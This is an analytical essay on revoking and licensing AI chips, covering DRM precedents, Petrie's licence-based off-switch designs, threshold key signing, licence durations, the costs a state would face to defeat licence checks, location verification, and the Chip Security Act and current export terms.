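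Google's Widevine system is widely used on phones and in browsers. At L1, its highest security level, a device decrypts and processes video in protected hardware. Android Authority's *Widevine explained* notes that many cheap streaming boxes lack the certification for high-definition or 4K streaming. If a model's protection is compromised, Google can downgrade its security level, and a service that requires L1 for high definition will then send it lower-resolution video.

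*DRM Announcements*, published by the licence-server company Axinom, sets out Google's revocation schedule. Google revokes or downgrades whole device models on the fourth Tuesday of each month and revokes individual devices daily. It treats browser software more as AACS treats software players. Chrome users began receiving a new Widevine module on October 28, 2025, and Google planned to revoke all earlier ones on January 20, 2026. Most browsers update automatically, so few viewers would notice.

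Downloads are an exception, because a device with a stored licence can play a film without requesting another. Google ended stored licences in desktop browsers in September 2025, leaving only licences that last for a single viewing. A revoked computer therefore has fewer ways to keep playing films, but honest viewers can no longer watch a downloaded film in a desktop browser on a plane.

Google revokes Android devices that have security flaws and no longer receive updates, but a streaming service can choose to serve them anyway, according to PallyCon, another licence provider. PallyCon allowed this by default to avoid cutting customers off suddenly, then reversed the default in May 2022. Services that still wanted viewers on Windows 7 or 8 in 2024 also had to override a revocation and risk losing films. CyberLink similarly chose to keep sending keys to outdated computers with PowerDVD.

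A mistaken revocation spreads as quickly as an intended one. On June 23, 2021, a wrongly revoked certificate interrupted licences for many Android devices. Pingoru's *DRMtoday incident* (2021) reports that the disruption lasted 8 hours and 50 minutes at one licence provider.

### What the owner still needs

These cases suggest that, in general, revocation constrains an unwilling owner to the extent that the device needs something new from the authority and the owner can't get it elsewhere.

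| What the owner wants | Does it need something new from the authority? | Can the owner get it elsewhere? | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline games on a banned console | No | Not needed | Little or none |
| Online play on a banned console | Access to the company's servers | Only by using another console | Lost on that console |
| Home-made software on a PlayStation 3 | No, once the key had leaked | Anyone with the key can sign | Little or none |
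| An old film on disc | No | Not needed | Usually none |
| A new film on disc | A key that opens the new key block | From another player's keys | Lost until another key leaks |
| A streamed film | A licence for each viewing | By using another device or a pirated copy | Lost, or lower quality |

Both parts of the condition matter. New AACS discs met the first part very well, since even a player that had never been online needed a fresh media key for each revision of the key block. But SlySoft was soon supplying a way to decrypt them. Naor and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme keeps revoked players out of the legal channel but can't stop people from setting up another channel. Once someone has decrypted a film and put it online, viewers don't need a working AACS player to watch it.

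Owners can get pirated games without Microsoft, but they need its servers to play against other Xbox Live members. The ban therefore worked well on owners who cared about online play and had hardly any effect on those content to play alone.

The authority can make owners more dependent on it by supplying less at once, as Google did when it replaced stored licences with a new licence for each viewing. But it can't easily take back what it has already supplied. An owner with a working player and old discs, or a console with enough games on it, can ignore every later revocation.

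Honest owners may stay offline too. A new film may not play on an offline disc player because AACS LA has revoked the player's shared keys, and the owner may not know that an update exists. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may be no update to install.

Even when the owner needs the authority, the penalty is at most the cost of a replacement device. Suppose someone has a banned $450 Switch 2 and saves $70 (an invented figure) on each pirated game. After seven games, they would have saved enough to buy a second console. They could then play genuine games online on the new console and keep the banned one offline for pirated copies.

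## Chips that stop without a renewed licence

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that would need a fresh signed permission, called a licence, to keep computing. To revoke such a chip, its governing authority would only have to stop issuing licences, and the chip would halt when its last one ran out. A banned console, by contrast, keeps running because it needs nothing more from its manufacturer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an early version, the "operating license" that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024. Researchers call the scheme offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the authority.

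### The firmware design of 2024

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing the identifier of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in under six days:

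10¹⁵ / (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds

The chip handles licences as follows:

1. When it starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and then looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before (so that an owner can't use a licence twice), that the allowance is reasonable, and that the authority's signature is valid. The firmware contains the public key for this last check.
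3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

For chips with no secure memory for recording used licence numbers, Petrie suggests using a nonce instead. The chip sends it with a request, the authority signs a permission for that request, and the chip verifies the reply and counts down the allowance. The disadvantage is that the owner has to contact the authority every time the chip restarts.

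The main design needs three hardware features:

- firmware verification, so that the chip won't run altered firmware without the licence check
- rollback protection, so that the owner can't go back to firmware from before the scheme
- memory that the owner can't rewrite, for the used licence numbers and the chip's identifier

Petrie infers from NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 has all three, but it is unclear how much of its secure memory is free. If the chip records licences in fuses, it may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last about eight years with 30-day licences, but little more than three months with daily ones. Restarts also use up fuses, because a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence.

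Petrie concedes that people with suitable equipment could tamper with the hardware to falsify the meter, avoid the usage checks or disable the halt, but argues only that this would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A software flaw could do more damage, because an owner could keep exploiting one faulty release on every chip whose rollback counter still allows it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, rate the firmware-based version as easy to implement but low in tamper resistance.

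Owners could also stockpile licences, which have no expiry date in this design. Petrie suggests that the authority issue more licences only after a chip attests that it has used its earlier ones. But an owner who had extracted the chip's attestation key could forge that evidence. Chips already sold have no licence check until their owners install the new firmware, so Petrie proposes making installation a condition of buying more chips.

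### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the licence check out of the firmware and into the chip's circuits. The design places thousands of small "security blocks" around the chip, each controlling something that the chip needs in order to work, such as a circuit for addition or a switch that routes data. Every block works independently:

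1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on.
2. It generates a 128-bit nonce, which the owner passes to the authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into the chip, and adds to its allowance.
5. It subtracts one for each operation and stops its part of the chip at zero.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

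The repetition is meant to make tampering impractical. Suppose an attacker has a method that disables 99% of the blocks it is tried on, and a chip has 1,000 blocks. If every block must be disabled and failures are independent, the chance of unlocking the whole chip is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

Both conditions matter. If the chip could still do useful work with 20 blocks locked, the same method would almost always succeed. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the layout to make sure every data path passes through several blocks. If all the blocks had the same design flaw, their failures would not be independent, because one method could defeat them all.

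Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip to guard against a shared flaw. Some would use a counter instead of random numbers, and others a different type of cryptography. One kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence must reveal 50 of them. About 100 licences over five years would expose at most half the secret, but daily licences would expose nearly all of it, so Petrie pairs these blocks with monthly licences.

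*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that if the blocks are spread out, no single tamper-proof barrier protects them. The alternative, one "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, would be easier to protect, but an attacker would have to defeat only that component.

### What exists so far

Neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype. The 2024 paper estimates that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. The blocks in the 2025 design would have to go into a new generation of chips, which would take years to replace the old ones.

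The nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a licensing system already in use. Intel On Demand shows that a processor can enforce a licence, but not that the enforcement would withstand an owner with a large budget and a strong reason to break it.

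NVIDIA opposes hardware off-switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company calls them "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and says its chips contain none. In *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) found no widely documented case of a chipmaker acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

US legislation has so far focused on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and report suspected diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors,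 plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify an operating licence (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026).

### The authority's signing key

To check licences, a chip needs only the authority's public key, whereas attestation requires it to hold a private key that a thief may want to steal. Someone who reads the chip's entire memory still can't sign licences, so extracting keys from chips, as in TEE.fail, would not help. The exception is a licensing block that shares secret bits or symmetric keys with the authority. Otherwise, the attacker would have to alter the chip, for example by substituting a different public key. Petrie's 2025 design wires the key into the circuit partly to prevent this.

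The most important secret is now the authority's private key. Anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences to every chip that relies on it, which is a class break that doesn't require opening any chips. Having thousands of blocks offers no protection, because they would all accept the thief's licences. In the firmware design, the manufacturer's signing key is just as dangerous, since a thief could use it to sign firmware with no licence check.

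Petrie proposes that several regulators approve each licence, for instance two thirds of them. They could do this with the threshold signing described earlier for root keys, so that the chip needs only one public key, however many regulators take part. If signing takes *t* of *n* shares, a thief needs *t* of them, and *n* − *t* + 1 holders can block every licence by refusing to sign:

| Shares needed to sign | Shares a thief needs | Refusals that block all licences | Shares that can be lost safely |
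|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring all nine signatures gives the best protection against theft, but lets any one regulator halt every chip.

The holders can also recover from the theft of a few shares without changing the public key. In the earlier toy example, the key 7 was hidden in the line 7 + 5x, which gave the shares 12, 17 and 22. The holders can jointly switch to another line through 7, such as

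share(x) = 7 + 9x mod 23

The new shares are 16, 2 and 11. Any two still give the key (2 × 16 − 2 = 30, which reduces to 7), but combining the old first share with the new second share gives 2 × 12 − 2 = 22, which is not the key. So a thief with one old share has to start again, as long as the holders destroy their old shares.

If a thief gets the complete key, recovery is much harder. With the firmware design, the manufacturer can release firmware containing a new public key, but an owner with forged licences has no reason to install it. Chips with a wired-in key can't change it unless the designer included a spare key and a way to retire the first. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, a thief with one key could forge licences for only a tenth of the chips, but the authority would have to store the keys separately to get this benefit.

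If the authority loses its key, every chip eventually stops. Petrie treats deliberate destruction of the key as an attack and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A thief could target any of these backups. New firmware is a better remedy for a lost key than for a stolen one, because owners want their chips to work and will install it.

The authority's members might also withhold their signatures because of a political dispute or government pressure. With the firmware design, the manufacturer could overrule them by releasing firmware with another public key, so the authority never fully controls the chips. With a wired-in key, nobody can overrule them. O'Gara and colleagues leave for further research the question of how several parties should issue licences.

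### How long a licence should last

Suppose a company runs 30,000 chips continuously on 30-day licences, with expiry dates spread evenly over the month. If the authority refuses all renewals from today, some chips stop within hours and others run for almost 30 days. The average is 15 days. About 1,000 chips stop each day, and together they can still do

30,000 × 15 = 450,000 chip-days of work

This assumes that the owner has no licences in reserve. One spare licence for each chip would raise the average to 45 days and the maximum to 60.

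Shorter licences make a refusal take effect sooner but make honest owners more dependent on the authority. The table shows the effect on the same 30,000 chips if each renews only at expiry. The last column is based on one courier visit per licence period, at an invented price of $1,000 a visit.

| Licence period | Average use left after a refusal | Maximum use left | Chips stopped by a three-day outage | Courier cost per year |
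|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 30,000 | $365,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | About 12,900 | About $52,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3,000 | About $12,000 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1,000 | About $4,000 |

Renewing early prevents most of these stoppages. If chips on 30-day licences renew after 15 days, an outage of up to 15 days stops none of them. But every chip then has between 15 and 30 days left, so the average time a chip keeps working after a refusal rises to 22.5 days.

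Couriers would bring licences to data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security. Daily visits would cost the company about $12 per chip per year, but a laboratory with eight chips would pay more than $45,000 per chip. With Petrie's 2024 design, a courier could deliver several numbered licences at once, which saves visits but lets the owner stockpile licences. With nonces, the courier has to collect the chips' requests before bringing back the licences.

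Short licence periods also require more signatures. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With threshold signing, several regulators would have to take part in each signature. Issuing one licence per block every 30 days would reduce the load to about 390 signatures a second.

Renewing licences more often also causes more mistaken shutdowns. If 1 renewal in 10,000 wrongly fails, a company with 30,000 chips loses three chips a day with daily licences, but one every ten days with 30-day licences. In a large training run, one failed chip can interrupt many others. O'Gara and colleagues describe a gentler option, in which a chip without a licence slows down instead of stopping.

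Mistakenly refusing to renew all of a company's licences would be far more serious. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, warn policymakers that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. If licences were daily, the company would lose all its chips within a day, before anyone had read its appeal. If they lasted 30 days and were staggered, it would lose about a thirtieth of its chips each day and could appeal while most of them were still running.

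For data centres with a reliable connection, seven-day licences renewed halfway through seem a reasonable compromise. Chips would keep running through a three-day outage, and any that were refused renewal would stop within a week. Sites that depend on couriers would probably need licences closer to 30 days. But in the 2025 design, a power cut ends even a 90-day licence, because every block restarts with an allowance of zero. The whole site then has to wait for new licences before it can compute again.

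## Whether revocation can constrain AI chips held by a noncooperative state

A noncooperative state is a government that holds AI chips and refuses to allow inspections, accept updates or comply with the authority that governs the chips. Such a government can keep chips in a guarded building for years, send them to its own laboratories and ignore foreign courts. Most of the owners described so far, by contrast, were companies or private customers with limited money and some reason to stay on good terms with the manufacturer.

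### What each kind of chip loses

Revocation has no effect on chips that lack a governance mechanism. These include older AI chips that can't attest and any chip whose keys the authority doesn't control, such as one the state designed itself.

If a chip can only attest, as with NVIDIA's H100, revoking its key stops it from proving what it is, but it still computes as fast as before. A company that sends its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) only to attested chips would not send them to the revoked chip. The manufacturer could also withhold updates, and inspectors under an international agreement could stop counting the chip as compliant.

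A state can also get around most of these losses. It can train its own models or use ones that anyone can download. A firmware update is usually the same file for every chip of a given type, so one customer in good standing could pass it to the state. To obtain protected weights, the state needs only one attestation key that verifiers still accept, and TEE.fail showed that an attacker can extract some such keys cheaply. The state could then copy the weights to all its revoked chips.

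A chip that needs a licence stops when its last one runs out, unless the state defeats the mechanism.

| Kind of chip | What revocation takes away | Does the chip still compute? |
|---|---|---|
| No governance mechanism | Nothing | Yes |
| Attestation only | Protected weights, updates, standing under an agreement | Yes |
| Licence required | Permission to run | Only until its licences run out |

Petrie explains that the licensing design relies on expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations if their owner keeps them offline and shields them from radio. The licence check therefore has to be in the chip before the state gets it. NVIDIA says its chips contain no off-switch, and Petrie reports no prototype of the licensing design, so the AI chips that states hold today probably either support only attestation or have no mechanism at all.

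### The case that revocation constrains a state

A state has to defeat the licence check on every chip it wants to use, and it may want to use a large number. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of developers using more than 100,000 H100s to train the most capable AI systems. If a specialist could unlock one chip a day (an invented figure), 100 specialists would need 1,000 days to unlock 100,000 chips.

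The delay matters because everyone else keeps buying chips. Petrie cites an estimate that the world's stock of NVIDIA computing power doubles every ten months. At that rate, a fleet that sits idle for two years shrinks to

2^(−24/10) ≈ 0.19

of its original share of the total. The state would still have all its chips, but they would count for about a fifth as much against its rivals'.

The state would also lose the manufacturer's support. Some chips are always failing in a large fleet, and an owner whose keys had been revoked would have to replace them from its own stock. It would also have to do without fixes for faulty firmware. In the earlier firmware design, Petrie suggests that manufacturers make the warranty depend on installing the licence check. That would probably persuade a company more than a government with spare chips.

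Refusing to cooperate is also hard to hide. If 100,000 chips stop requesting licences in the same month, the authority knows something has happened, and other governments can respond with sanctions or by stopping further sales. How much this matters depends on whether the state wants secrecy. O'Gara and colleagues adopt an earlier classification that separates covert attackers, who will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, from open attackers, who don't care. A covert attacker has to unlock chips without leaving traces that an inspector might find, while an open attacker faces only the expense and delay of unlocking them.

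### The case that it doesn't

A state that has the chips can attempt an attack as often as it likes and ruin hundreds of them while it learns, and the authority can't change the design of chips that have already shipped. Petrie's 2025 paper focuses on a secret non-state project with about $1 billion. It treats a government with physical access as a harder case to defend against, because a government may have helped design or make the chips and may know of unpublished cryptographic weaknesses.

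Petrie designed the thousands of security blocks so that a method that works on one chip would not easily work on others, but nobody has tested them. A state might also avoid having to open chips by stealing the authority's licence-signing key. The reported intrusion into Gemalto, the SIM manufacturer, suggests that intelligence agencies target stores of keys.

Manufacturers have found software restrictions hard to maintain even against ordinary customers. In 2021 NVIDIA limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Petrie's 2024 paper cites this limit to show that licensing firmware would be fairly simple to write, but within weeks of introducing it, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed it from one model, so customers could bypass it without a laboratory.

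Finally, the state may be able to make or buy other chips. Even if these were worse than the revoked ones, they could be good enough for the state to manage without a licence.

### A break-even for 100,000 chips

Suppose a state holds 100,000 chips, each worth $30,000, that need licences. Developing a way to defeat the licence check costs $50 million, and applying it costs another $2,000 per chip. These figures are illustrative.

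cost of defeating the check = 50 million + (100,000 × 2,000) = $250 million  
value of the chips = 100,000 × 30,000 = $3 billion

The state would spend a twelfth of what the chips are worth, so refusing licences would delay it but probably not stop it. The answer changes when the cost per chip reaches

(3 billion − 50 million) / 100,000 = $29,500

| Cost per chip | Total cost | Share of the chips' value |
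|---|---|---|
| $200 | $70 million | 2% |
| $2,000 | $250 million | 8% |
| $10,000 | $1.05 billion | 35% |
| $29,500 | $3 billion | 100% |
| $40,000 | $4.05 billion | 135% |

The fixed cost makes little difference at this scale. If developing the method cost $500 million instead of $50 million, the threshold would fall only to $25,000 per chip. The method also does not have to be reliable. At $2,000 per attempt, the state would recover its costs if just one chip in twelve survived.

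The fixed cost matters much more to someone with few chips. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would pay $52 million to unlock hardware worth $30 million, and would need about 1,800 chips to break even. Licensing is therefore a better defence against smugglers than against governments, provided that no government shares its method with smugglers.

Several other assumptions could move the threshold:

- If the work takes two years and chips lose 40% of their value each year (an invented rate), each is worth $10,800 by the end, and the threshold falls to $10,300.
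- If the state can get the same computing power from domestic chips at $15,000 each, it won't pay more than that to unlock a foreign one, and the threshold falls to $14,500. But revocation then does less harm too.
- If an embargo prevents the state from buying any replacement, an unlocked chip may be worth far more to it than $30,000, and the threshold rises.

The state may also lose something by defecting, such as future trade. In the original example, that loss would have to exceed $2.75 billion to change the answer. A state that expects to stay under embargo whatever it does would lose little more by defecting.

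No public measurement establishes what it would cost, per chip, to make locked chips compute. The cheap TEE.fail equipment does a different task, extracting attestation keys. The Chip Security Act might eventually provide an official estimate. The text that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House of Representatives in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating chip security methods "at-scale". The first estimate would be due within two years of the bill becoming law.

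### Location verification

One way to find diverted chips, the main aim of the Chip Security Act, is to measure how quickly a chip replies. O'Gara and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other servers do the same, and the authority combines their results to estimate where the chip is.

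Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the round-trip time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A faster link could make a chip seem closer than it is, but even a signal traveling at the speed of light in a vacuum could cover only 1,500 km each way in that time.

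A slow reply is harder to interpret, because network congestion could also cause it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements can't rule that out. This would catch more smugglers but also cast suspicion on honest owners with poor connections.

The method depends on the chip's owner being unable to read its key. Anyone who copied the key to a machine near the server could have that machine answer promptly while the real chip worked elsewhere. A state that doesn't mind being caught can leave the chip offline. The authority then learns that the chip is missing, but not where it is or how to stop it.

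NVIDIA opposes off-switches but has accepted location checks. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Eastland reports that NVIDIA and others in an industry group had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

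Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It is a small program on the customer's servers, not a GPS receiver or remote off-switch inside the chip (World Journal, *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*). A noncooperative state could therefore decline to run it.

The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, and NVIDIA also plans to inspect sites after delivery. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for refusing. Cloud providers that refuse may lose official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify. This gives NVIDIA leverage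 over companies that want to keep buying from it, but not over a government that already has its chips and does not expect to get more.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was introduced in the House on May 15, 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*). Supporters pointed to a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted NVIDIA chips, and to criminal charges over smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

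Supporters then tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence package. By November 2026, the Senate's version of the package included the bill, and the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that the last committee chairman who had to approve the bill did so on December 3. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

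Huizenga's text of June 28 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be outside the chip. Regular audits of a data centre would qualify, as would statements from a trustworthy American company that all the chips are still there. The rules could require a report to the department if a check fails.

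The same text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside an approved area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The text doesn't appear to forbid the department from using its powers under other laws. The final wording could differ, although Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little.

The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not affect a chip that a noncooperative state already holds and never moves. The Act could still reduce the number of chips that reach such a state by making resale riskier for companies.

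### Current export terms

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and began reviewing them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists four conditions: shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number that went to US customers, an independent party had to test the chips in the United States, the government charged a 25% tariff when the chips arrived there on the way to China, and buyers had to follow screening rules. None of these conditions gives the US government a technical means to disable a chip after delivery.

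NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, but announced on November 17, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The US still bans exports of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The AI Overwatch Act, part of a defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least another 18 months.

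China had largely refused deliveries of the licensed H200 chips even before NVIDIA stopped them, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Financial Express says Beijing restricted them because it wants companies to use domestic processors.

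A government that refuses chips it could have bought is unlikely to concede much to keep them licensed. Chinese companies seem to want the chips more, given the smuggling cases and the fact that they rent NVIDIA chips in other countries. The threat of revocation might influence those companies more than their government.

On November 16, the United States moved to restrict chip sales to foreign data centres that could give Chinese companies remote access, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Standard lists Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand among the countries affected. Rented chips, however, are the easiest to take back, because the customer needs the operator's continuing permission and the operator can close the account without defeating any hardware. The operator can't recover a model that the customer has already trained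 and downloaded, which is a reason to restrict access beforehand.

The Match Act, also in the defence package, is aimed at China's domestic substitutes for foreign chips. It would press US allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China and require foreign toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines there. If it slowed China's chip production, foreign chips would be harder to replace, so losing a licence would do China more harm. China would then also have more reason to break the licence check.

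### The buyers' objection

A government that stops selling ordinary chips to a country can't affect the ones it has already delivered. If the chips need licences to run, it can threaten the delivered ones too. A country with 100,000 chips on 30-day licences could lose the use of $3 billion of equipment within a month, perhaps over a trade dispute unrelated to AI.

China raised a similar concern on July 31, 2025, when its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to meet US export limits for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and the following week it published an argument that kill switches would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in reassuring buyers, but the concern about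 coercion doesn't depend on its motives. The concern also extends beyond America's rivals, since the November rule affects data centres in Southeast Asia because of who their customers might be.

One reply is that buyers may otherwise get no chips at all. The original bill, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), argues that better security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. O'Gara and colleagues agree this is possible but warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before relaxing any controls. A buyer could therefore accept the risk of revocation and get little in return.

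Shared control is a more direct answer. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests that the countries in an international agreement could authorise chips together. Suppose there are nine shares of the signing key, of which the United States and its allies hold three, China and its partners hold three, and neutral countries hold three. The protection depends on how many shares it takes to sign a licence:

| Shares needed to sign | Can a bloc license its own chips alone? | Can a bloc cut off the other alone? |
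|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | Yes | No |
| 5 of 9 | No | No |
| 7 of 9 | No | Yes |

A threshold of three would constrain neither bloc, while a threshold of seven would let either coerce the other. Five is the best choice here because each bloc would have to persuade two neutral holders either to license its own chips or to block its rival's. This works only if the neutral countries can resist pressure from both sides and the manufacturer cannot overrule the holders by releasing new firmware, as it could in Petrie's 2024 design.

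An appeal would protect a buyer further if the chips kept running until a decision. Suppose an appeal takes 60 days and a chip has a useful life of five years. A guilty state would gain

60 / (5 × 365) ≈ 3%

of the chips' lifetime use, worth about $100 million for the fleet in the example. That seems a reasonable price for not shutting down an innocent country's data centres by mistake. In an emergency, such as a dangerous training run already under way, 60 days could be far too long, so the agreement would need a faster procedure with a higher standard of evidence.

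Buyers would also have to trust the chips. Petrie says that outsiders would need to examine the design, manufacturing and key handling, and recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Each licence request also involves sending about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, and operators who keep their chips offline may worry that someone could hide stolen data in these requests.

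Governments would first have to agree to such an arrangement. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide system for pausing dangerous AI training, with chip licensing, a chip registry and inspections. They don't assume that the political will exists. A state that joined would have a vote on licences and a right of appeal. It would lose both if it left, but it would still have the chips.

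The authority also has to use its power sparingly. If it refuses licences over a tariff dispute, every other buyer has a reason to stockpile licences, fund domestic chips or look for ways to defeat the check. Each of these makes later refusals less effective, even when they respond to a real danger.
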